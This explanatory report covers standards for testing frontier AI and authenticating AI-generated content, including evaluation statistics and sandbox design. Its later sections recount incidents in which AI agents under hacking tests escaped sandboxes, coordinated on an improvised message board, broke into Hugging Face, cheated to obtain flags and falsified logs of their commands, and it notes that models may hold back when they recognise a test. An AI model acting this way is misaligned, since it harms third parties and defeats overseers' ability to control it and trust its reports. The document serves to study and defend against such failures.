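# Technical standards for testing frontier AI in controlled environments and for authenticating AI-generated content

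## What technical standards are and who writes them for AI

A technical standard is a published set of requirements precise enough that two people who check the same product against it reach the same verdict. Standards specify the thread of a screw, the layout of a JPEG file and how laboratories measure antimony in steel. Governments and companies want standards for two tasks in advanced AI. The first is testing what a system can do while it runs in a controlled environment, cut off from anything it could damage. The second is marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a sign of origin that other people can check.

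Both jobs concern the same kind of product. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process has adjusted on large amounts of data, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Language models work in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or a part of a longer one, and they write by choosing one token after another. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or browsing the web. The official American definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers systems that interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on their own in service of a specified goal. Such a system may also contain several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. (NIST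 is the US measurement institute; the other two are the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.)

The "super intelligence" in that title just means AI. President Trump renamed the technology by executive order, and *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to change its documents and digital systems to match. American government papers from October 2026 on therefore often use "SI" where earlier ones used "AI".

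Any check can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a report of something that isn't there, such as when a detector reports an AI watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself, in a photograph that never had one. A missed detection is a failure to find a watermark that is there. An evaluator testing a model can likewise report a dangerous ability that the model lacks or overlook one that it has. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If an operator requires stronger evidence before the detector reports a watermark, false positives fall and missed detections rise.

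### Laws, guidelines, codes and benchmarks

Unlike a law, a technical standard binds nobody until a law, a contract or a large customer requires it. Most laws are much less detailed than standards. EU law, for example, requires AI-generated content to be marked, but the wording of that requirement alone does not give an engineer enough detail to build a mark.

Guidelines contain advice, so an evaluator can learn from one but cannot fail to comply with it. The drafting rules of ISO, the largest international standards body, reserve the word "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a guideline consists mostly of recommendations. One example from July 2026 is the best-practice document on AI evaluations by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes. Its scope is narrow and leaves out how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, adversarial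 probing of a system's safeguards, and problems specific to testing agents.

A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies sign, often to show a regulator how they intend to obey a law. A code usually takes less time to write than a standard, but it covers only the companies that sign it. Many of its commitments concern how a company behaves, which is harder to inspect than a file or a test log.

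A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, but it doesn't specify what score is good enough. NIST runs a programme of this kind, called AITE, which tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance. It starts with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A standard could refer to a benchmark, as a building code refers to a fire test, but somebody would still have to write the requirement that uses it.

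### Formats, procedures and thresholds

A standard can require a format, a procedure or a performance threshold. These kinds of requirement differ greatly in how easily independent assessors can agree on whether something meets them.

JPEG Trust is an international standard that sets a format for recording where an image came from. It stores this information in a "Trust Record" inside the file. Under clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), the record's description box "shall have a label of c2pa" and must carry a particular identification number of 32 hexadecimal digits. The record must also contain at least one manifest, which is a bundle of statements about the image. A short program can check these requirements, and anyone who runs a correct version of it gets the same answer, with almost no effort and without having to form an opinion about the image. But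 the check covers very little, because a correctly formed record can still contain a false statement about who made the picture.

A procedure sets out the steps people follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guideline in January 2026, divides evaluation into three stages: define the objective and select benchmarks, implement and run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. If a standards body turned these stages into requirements, an assessor could verify from dated records that the laboratory wrote down its objective before it ran anything, and a second assessor would almost certainly agree. However, two competent assessors might well disagree about whether the chosen benchmark suits the objective. Procedures can therefore be standardised in part, but the part that is hard to standardise often affects the result most.

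Thresholds are the hardest. A rule might allow a model to be sold only if it can complete fewer than 20% of a certain class of hacking tasks. If a laboratory draws 100 tasks at random from that class and the model completes 18, it seems to pass. But the usual 95% margin for a sample of that size is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the model's rate over the whole class could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 26%. A second laboratory with its own 100 tasks could easily count 22 and fail the same model.

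The rule would also have to specify which rate it means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. The two can differ and need separate calculations, as ExecutiveGov noted. Keller and colleagues tested their statistical method on 22 frontier language models and three popular benchmarks, and found that it estimated generalized accuracy correctly and measured the uncertainty more efficiently than the simpler methods in common use. The method helps a laboratory report an honest margin, but it does not help anyone choose the 20%, which depends on how much risk a society will accept and how hard the laboratory tried to bring out the model's full ability.

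In JPEG Trust, for example, ISO/IEC standardized the format of the record but not the criteria for trusting it, reasoning that no single trust model could suit everyone. Users write their own "trust profile", a set of rules for judging the information in the record, and software applies it to produce a report. A newspaper and an insurer can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same record while both complying with the standard.

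### The bodies that write the documents

The same organisations deal with hacking tests and with labels on pictures because both require evidence that outsiders can check without trusting the developer. A company that says its model cannot help build a weapon benefits from being believed, and so does a person who says that a video is a genuine recording. Standards bodies have long experience with this sort of problem because they write the rules that laboratories use to repeat one another's measurements and that software uses to verify digital signatures. Repeating a test of a frontier model is harder than verifying a signature, which anyone can do on a laptop, because it requires access to the model, skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

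**NIST**, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its documents on AI are guidelines, taxonomies and research reports. Much of the work on frontier models comes from a small unit that began as the US AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's tasks, which include voluntary guidelines, voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Delegates bring national interests to standards committees, and the unit has a mandate to work with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

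The unit's independence matters if outsiders are to rely on what it says. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, cited two former officials who said that the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and it had stopped publishing its research. Guidance documents still kept appearing, including the draft on AI-driven "uplift" (how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it), which came out sixteen days after the story.

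NIST also publishes work that supports other standards but does not itself test anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and defines the terms. Shared definitions are necessary because two assessors cannot agree on whether a product resists "poisoning" if they use the word differently. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft four-stage method that an organisation can use to design an assessment for its own needs. Tailoring a test makes it more useful to the organisation that runs it, but makes the result harder to compare with anyone else's.

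The **International Organization for Standardization (ISO)** and the **International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)** publish International Standards and run a joint committee for information technology. Their members are national bodies, one for each country, which send experts to the committees and vote. According to ISO's regular list of drafts, a Draft International Standard needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. A confirmation vote on a final draft normally follows.

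The comments in such votes often concern smaller details than an outsider would expect. One draft, ISO/DIS 22144, describes Content Credentials, a system of signed records about where a file came from. ISO put it on a fast track, where a positive vote leads straight to publication. In *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) recorded a "No". Its main complaint was that the draft cited an outdated version of Dublin Core, a vocabulary for describing documents; it did not object to the cryptography. The version matters because when a standard cites the wrong edition of another standard, two programmers who both follow it in good faith can build different products.

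**CEN, CENELEC and ETSI** write European standards. ETSI covers telecommunications, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and CEN covers most other fields. They are particularly important because they write harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Companies can prove compliance in another way, but this is harder and few do it.

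The **International Telecommunication Union (ITU)** is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its standards, called Recommendations, become compulsory only where a country adopts them into its law.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that started in 2021 and publishes the Content Credentials specification. According to Dublin Core, it operates as a project of the Joint Development Foundation and has a steering committee of technology and media organisations, a public repository for the technical text and a conformance programme. C2PA announced that TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026. By the coalition's count, more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials (C2PA, 2026). This count doesn't measure how many files carry Content Credentials or how many viewers look at them.

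Industry groups can write specifications faster than ISO because they do not have to wait for national votes. They often then take the finished text to ISO for wider recognition. For example, ISO/DIS 22144 sets out C2PA's architecture, and the label "c2pa" in every JPEG Trust record also comes from C2PA.

### Where the main documents stood in December 2026

Besides the documents above, the table includes two more from NIST's AI 800 series. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) is a draft for developers on managing the risk that other people deliberately use their models to cause harm. The report on monitoring AI systems after release (NIST, 2026) collects gaps and open questions from three workshops and a literature review. The uplift draft is open for comment through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The date for the Content Credentials draft comes from the sales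 listing for ISO's *Authenticity of Information* (2025), which is 165 pages long and costs 154.60 euros.

| Document | Issuer or authors | What it contains | Latest dated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, misuse risk | NIST | Guideline | Second public draft; comments to March 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | NIST | Guideline on procedure | First public draft, January 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3, statistical models | Keller and colleagues | Research report | Published February 2026 |
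| NIST AI 800-4, monitoring after release | NIST | Research report | Published March 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801, uplift | NIST | Guideline on procedure | First public draft, November 2026; comments to February 22, 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series, testing of AI | ISO/IEC | Procedures | Part 2, an overview, published as a technical specification in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 21617-1, JPEG Trust | ISO/IEC | Format | Published January 2025; marked for revision February 2026 |
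| ISO 22144, Content Credentials | ISO | Format | Draft International Standard, January 2025 |
| Content Credentials 2.3 | C2PA | Format | Released February 2026 |

None of these documents sets a pass mark for a frontier model. The content standards specify formats, so a software maker can already build to them and fail a conformance check. NIST's testing guidelines are voluntary drafts that may still change, and they give an outside assessor no list of requirements for disputing a developer's claim to follow them.

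## Specifying the test and reporting its result

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of completing each task in a hacking test on each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a score of around 10%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report around 65%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Both scores are correct, but nobody can compare them if the reports leave out the number of attempts, and a developer who has both can publish whichever suits it.

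Evaluators can prevent this by fixing such choices before they run the model, which researchers in many fields call preregistration. The best-practice document from NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, describes a strict form in which evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. Drafting the report early is awkward, but it makes evaluators decide what they would conclude from a high or low score before they know which they will get.

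### Choices to fix before the run

An evaluator should state the claim before running the test, because the rest of the test depends on it and because an evaluator who picks the claim afterwards can usually find one that the scores support. "Good at hacking" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that a model with its safeguards removed, given one attempt per network, breaks into fewer than 35% of simulated company networks of a stated size and kind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting checklist for tests of chemical and biological risk, also asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability.

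A product name does not identify a model precisely enough. The developer may update the model behind the name, and companies that host the same model can limit it to less text at a time or round its internal numbers to save computing power. NAAIMES warns that such differences can change what the model can do and are hard to spot in an average score. An evaluator who overlooks one will mistake the effects of the host's settings for properties of the model. The specification should therefore name the version, the host and every known setting, and the evaluator should compare a few early results with the developer's published scores.

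Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user would get today, while testing with them off measures what someone could get by tricking the model past them or stealing it. The choice can change the verdict. For example, a model that completes 12 of 40 tasks scores 30%, but if ten of the 28 failures were refusals, it completed 12 of the 30 tasks it tried, or 40%. A good report gives both results, because testing only with safeguards on can make a model look safer than it will be once someone finds a way around them, and testing only with them off exaggerates the present risk from a model with working filters.

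Outsiders can't remove safeguards from a closed model without the developer's help. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which the US center (since renamed CAISSI) tests models before release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models.

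This is better access than most outside evaluators have. How well the center used it is difficult to judge from the announcement, because NIST gave a total without the tasks, the scores or the time spent, and "frequently" could mean that some tests ran with the safeguards still on. Other laboratories cannot repeat a classified test. The arrangements are also voluntary, as is the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House completed in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

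Testers should choose the model's tools with the same care, because an agent with a command line and a notepad for its plans will do better than a bare model that can only describe what it would type. If the model has too few tools, its score will understate what a real attacker could achieve. Tools that are too good, such as a library of ready-made exploits, give the model credit for other people's work. A sensible rule is to give the model whatever tools its likely users or misusers would have.

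Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model to show its full ability. They reword instructions that the model misread, try different software around it, or train it further on similar tasks. Too little elicitation produces a score that understates the model's ability. The score can also be too high if an evaluator adjusts a prompt until the model passes 40 particular tasks and then scores it on those same tasks, because the prompt has been partly fitted to them.

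NAAIMES counts this among the most common and damaging mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three non-overlapping groups: two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. A laboratory that wants a final score on 40 untouched tasks would therefore need between 133 and 200 tasks in total. Good tasks are expensive to write, so a small laboratory will be tempted to tune on the tasks it reports. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a laboratory with thousands of tasks can tune on a much smaller share.

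The budget has two parts, tokens and attempts. More tokens let a model reason for longer, which generally raises its score by an amount that varies by field. The right number of attempts depends on how easily a person misusing the model could notice a failure and try again. A hacker can often run ten attacks and see at once which one worked, so it is realistic to count any success in ten attempts. Someone who follows a faulty recipe for a toxin may lose weeks without learning what went wrong, so the single-attempt success rate better reflects the danger. Developers already vary the budget by subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in hacking tests and "pass@5" results, which count any success in five attempts, in some weapons tests.

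A score of 30% is hard to interpret without a baseline. An earlier model is the easiest baseline, because the laboratory can run it on the same tasks under the same settings. The comparison shows whether ability is rising, but not whether either model is dangerous. Human experts give a more meaningful comparison if the report states who they were, how long they had and which tools they used. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether "above human average" means better than professors or better than the general public.

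The human figure is also an estimate. If experts complete 14 of the 40 tasks, their true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 50%, so 35% is an unreliable threshold. People and models may find different things hard. Keller and colleagues compared the difficulty labels that question writers gave in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, with how difficult 22 models found the questions, and saw only a weak relation.

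The last choice is when to stop. Each attempt needs a fixed end, such as success or a token limit, because an evaluator who manually stops runs that look hopeless will stop some that would have recovered. The evaluation as a whole also needs a fixed end. If every batch of tasks has a 5% chance of giving a false pass, a laboratory that runs up to five batches and stops at the first pass has a 23% chance of getting one.

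NAAIMES advises evaluators to read transcripts, the full records of what the model did, particularly those of failed or odd runs. This is a good way to find bugs, but a laboratory that repairs and repeats only failed runs can bias the score upward by correcting only the errors that lowered it. Its rule for repeating a run should therefore apply to successful runs as well.

### What the published documents ask for

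NIST AI 800-2 treats most of these choices as matters of good practice. NIST took comments on the initial public draft until March 31, 2026, and NAAIMES was still building on that draft in July. Under the draft, evaluators should record their settings, account for uncertainty, consider reporting each task's result beside the average, and make "qualified claims", meaning conclusions that state their limits. The draft lists releasing transcripts only as an "emerging" practice. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from the organisation The Box Commons, argues that NIST should also cover evaluation for certification, because the results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance.

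The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, although signing it is optional and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model, were to start on August 2, 2026. The safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Its third appendix deals with evaluations, and signatories promise to:

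- make their tests valid inside the laboratory, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible;
- use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation that matches what relevant misusers could manage and how the model's future products will work;
- give evaluators enough computing power, staff and access, including where appropriate the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, with 20 business days as an example that suits most cases;
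- bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody suitable.

Two assessors could easily disagree about "state-of-the-art" or "adequate", but the reporting duties are easier to check. Before release, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report with all the relevant results, an account of how it ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents a company from choosing flattering examples, but five samples may be too few. If a fault had spoiled four of 40 runs, five random samples would miss all four 57% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem.

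STREAM is for public reports. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. The criteria cover the threat, the construction of the test, elicitation, performance, baselines and interpretation. Several call for details that a developer would not naturally volunteer, such as how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release, whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation, and what finding would prove the conclusion wrong.

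When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. This would not be a big change, since several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). A company can meet every STREAM criterion with a poor test, because the checklist covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation.

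OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows why such detail is needed. It included ProtocolQA, a published benchmark about laboratory procedures, but OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic. Anyone who compared the score with earlier ProtocolQA results without knowing of the change was therefore comparing two different tests.

### Twelve tasks out of forty

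In a variation on the earlier example, the model again completes 12 of 40 tasks but refuses none, and its developer has promised extra security for any model that can complete 35% or more. The model's score is 30%, with a margin of error because the score depends partly on which tasks happened to be chosen.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that margin for a share. It contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. With p for the observed share, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

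(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.30 and n = 40, the Wilson interval has a centre of 31.8% and a margin of 13.7 percentage points, so it runs from about 18% to 45%. The simpler margin in common use, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable in small samples. If a model completes none of the 40 tasks, this margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to about 9%.

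The threshold of 35% lies well inside the interval. A model whose true rate is exactly 35% would complete 12 or fewer of 40 tasks about three times in ten. Neither the developer nor a critic can therefore say with 95% confidence whether the model is below or above the threshold. With 40 tasks, the whole interval falls below 35% only if the model completes 8 or fewer, and above 35% only if it completes 20 or more. The laboratory would need around 350 tasks to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 35%.

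The rule for treating an inconclusive result has to be set before the test. If extra security applies only once a test has shown that the model is above 35%, this model does not need it. If the developer has to show that the model is below 35%, the same result on the 12 tasks means that it does. For dangerous abilities the stricter rule makes more sense, because it gives the developer a reason to pay for more tasks, while the lenient rule favours a developer who runs a small, imprecise test. The EU code requires signatories to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but does not specify its size.

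A laboratory short of tasks might run each of the 40 ten times, but this can make the result look more precise than it is. Suppose the model always completes the same 12 tasks and always fails the other 28. It now has 120 successes in 400 runs, for which the formula gives an interval from 26% to 34.7%, and the model seems to have passed. But the laboratory has learned nothing more about the wider population of tasks, because it has only repeated the same 40.

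In general, the uncertainty has two sources. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the model's luck differs between attempts at the same task. For n tasks with k attempts each, the variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(nk)

where B is the variance between tasks and W the variance within them. Extra attempts shrink only the part with W. If the two are equal in the example, one attempt at each of 40 tasks gives a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, and ten attempts at each bring it down to 5.4. Infinitely many attempts would still leave 5.1. One attempt at each of 400 tasks, which costs the same computing power as ten attempts at 40, gives 2.3.

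How much of the variance comes from differences between questions, and how much from repeated attempts at the same question, depends on the test. NIST AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, compares two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On a test of formal logic, scores varied less between questions and more between attempts. Extra attempts at each question would therefore help more on the logic test. The report's statistical model estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. It needs more assumptions than plain averaging, but the evaluator can check some of them.

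The wider population of tasks matters only if the claim is about it. A laboratory that wants to know how a model does on these exact 40 tasks doesn't need to test it on others, so repeated attempts are the right way to spend the money. Repeated attempts also measure consistency, which an average hides. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argued for several runs per task as a basic requirement, based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Two agents can have the same average even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second because it doesn't know which tasks those will be.

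### What a low score leaves open

The interval from 18% to 45% allows for luck in the choice of tasks and in the attempts, but not for the possibility that a better prompt would have doubled the score. No formula can add this, because the evaluators used the methods they happened to think of, rather than a sample from a larger set like the 40 tasks.

As a result, a high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. If a model breaks into a network and the scorer is correct, the model can break into that network. A failure shows only that these testers did not get it to do so with their tools and budget, and its real ability may be well above its score. The model may also have recognised the test and held back, which evaluators cannot rule out just because it never mentioned being tested.

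Evaluators can narrow this gap. The most useful thing they can report is how the score changed as they tried harder. If doubling the token budget still raised the score, the model could have scored higher with a larger budget. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only about the kind of effort the evaluators increased, and a new tool or further training might still raise the score. An independent team with its own methods adds more than another month of work by the first team, which has probably used up its best ideas.

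Twenty business days is a reasonable period for running a test properly, but after release thousands of people may spend years on the same model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* includes a commitment to match the elicitation abilities of misusers, which is the right aim but probably not achievable for a popular model. A developer can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level at which it expects real harm.

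### An entry that another laboratory could reproduce

McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the model version, the tasks or the software around the model are private. To make an entry reproducible, a laboratory therefore has to state where others can get them, and it should also state how closely a repeat ought to match the original result. If half the variance lies within tasks, two sound runs on the same 40 tasks can easily differ by five or six successes, so a second laboratory that counts 16 has not refuted the first laboratory's result.

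The entry below is for an imaginary model and uses the numbers from the worked example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model X can complete fewer than 35% of break-ins on simulated small-office networks, one attempt each |
| Decision rule, set before the run | The claim stands only if the whole 95% Wilson interval is below 35% |
| Model | Build of March 1, 2026, on the developer's servers, with no rounding of its numbers |
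| Safeguards | Removed; no refusals in 40 tasks |
| Tasks | Version 2.1.0, 160 tasks: 4 for exploration, 116 for tuning, 40 chosen at random for the final run |
| Tools | Command line, Python and a notes file; no internet |
| Elicitation | Four people for 20 business days; 31 prompts, all on file; no further training |
| Budget | One attempt per task, up to 2 million tokens, highest reasoning setting |
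| Stopping rule | An attempt ends at success or the token limit; the evaluation ends after 40 tasks; repeats only after server faults, whatever the outcome |
| Scorer | A program that checks for a secret code from the target machine; exact version on file |
| Baselines | Previous model under the same settings: 7 of 40. No human baseline, because each task takes an expert about a day |
| Result | 12 of 40 (30%); 95% Wilson interval 18% to 45% |
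| Effect of more effort | On the tuning tasks, 28 of 116 at 1 million tokens and 34 of 116 at 2 million |
| Expected agreement | A repeat on the same 40 tasks should come within about six successes |
| Conclusion | The test did not establish the claim. The score was still rising with the budget, so the model's ability may be higher |
| Access for a repeat | A national AI institute holds the model build, tasks, software, settings and all 40 transcripts |

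## Isolating the test environment

The entry for Model X lists "no internet" as a test condition. Someone has to enforce that condition, and it should be possible for someone else to check it. A sandbox is the isolated part of the test environment in which a model's actions take effect. It protects outsiders from a model that may be practising attacks with its safeguards off. It also stops the model from looking up answers, so that the result reflects the model's own ability.

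### What each layer is for

Any software barrier may have undiscovered flaws, so a standard can specify several layers and require that a failure in one does not open the others.

The innermost layer of isolation is a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated group of programs that shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Containers start faster and cost less, but a flaw in the shared kernel can let a program escape to the host. A standard might accept containers for testing arithmetic but require virtual machines for testing hacking.

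Network rules determine which other computers the sandbox can reach. It is safest to block all connections and then permit a short list of destinations. Each credential (a password or digital key) should be issued for one run, open only one service, and expire when the run ends.

Services shared between sandboxes can weaken isolation and are easy to overlook. Agents often need to install software, and a laboratory may let them do so without internet access by running an internal package store, a server that keeps copies of public software. But the store itself may have internet access, and many sandboxes may use it, so it can become a route to the outside world or to other agents. If agents share information, their scores also no longer measure what one agent can do alone.

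The other layers limit the damage when something goes wrong. Logs should go somewhere the model cannot reach, so that investigators can trust them. Limits on tokens, computing time and money restrict how long an agent can keep trying after it has run out of sensible approaches. Alerts must reach someone with the authority to stop the run. The laboratory should also practise the shutdown, because an agent that has got out may have left programs or working credentials elsewhere that can outlast the run.

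### How Inspect separates the model from its actions

Inspect is an open-source testing toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. UK AISI has helped several other evaluators adopt its sandboxes, including the US center and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Both the model and Inspect, which runs the test, stay outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and returns the output.

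The container isolates only part of an evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it requests through a particular function runs in the container. If a laboratory writes its own tool for downloading web pages, that tool can reach the internet even when the container can't, and an inspector who examined only the container would miss this.

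Inspect gives each attempt at a task its own sandbox, and by default the container has no network access. However, if a laboratory supplies its own configuration file, that file replaces Inspect's settings completely, including the line that turns the network off. Docker, the container software, allows outgoing internet connections by default, so a laboratory that leaves this line out of its file can accidentally give a dangerous test internet access.

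Inspect also blocks containers from writing to folders on the host computer, since an agent with that access could change the settings for later runs. It checks that Docker is recent enough to support Inspect's features, but doesn't check whether security updates are installed. UK AISI warns that a capable model may gain full administrator rights inside its container. Laboratories can use the same toolkit with virtual machines for more dangerous tests.

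Configuration errors can stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests, all built by one outside partner. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One case occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

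### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to turn a specified software weakness into a working attack and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI used the test to measure its models' hacking ability and decide what safeguards they needed, so it turned off the filters that normally block such work. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

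OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, in its own container and without direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's internal network that could reach the internet to fetch packages. Many runs used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to communicate with each other and get online.

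METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

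#### Tasks without a solution

The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow an attack. ExploitGym included such tasks unintentionally, as it is sometimes difficult to tell whether a weakness can lead to a working attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

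Some of the 198 tasks may only be very hard. A standard could require whoever writes a task to supply a working solution, and the laboratory to give the model a way to report a broken task and stop. If nobody can supply a solution, the laboratory could at least give the model less time on that task, because OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work.

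OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' attempts to find solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already obtained flags by cheating and wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them. Because it did not, the attack could not have raised their scores.

#### Falsified logs

METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96 of them, or about 7%, recorded a different command from the one the agent had run. All the examples METR saw were small trials, but it could not rule out larger or subtler ones because its automated search had missed some cases the investigators knew about.

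OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since METR read transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have meant a different set of records, but METR's account is better supported because it includes a count and examples.

Moving the log out of the sandbox would solve only part of this problem. If an agent can alter the program that reports its commands, even a well-protected log will store false reports. A standard should therefore also require a second record from another source, such as the network equipment, so that reviewers can compare the two.

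#### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant this was. On June 27, two weeks before the agents first ran code at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

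On July 4, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator rights to the service. It then rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new runs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents regained internet access on July 8.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. An alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

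METR's evidence is weaker on why the isolation failed. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded the safeguards, the planned repairs and anything after July 13. The explanation therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, although it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

#### What OpenAI changed

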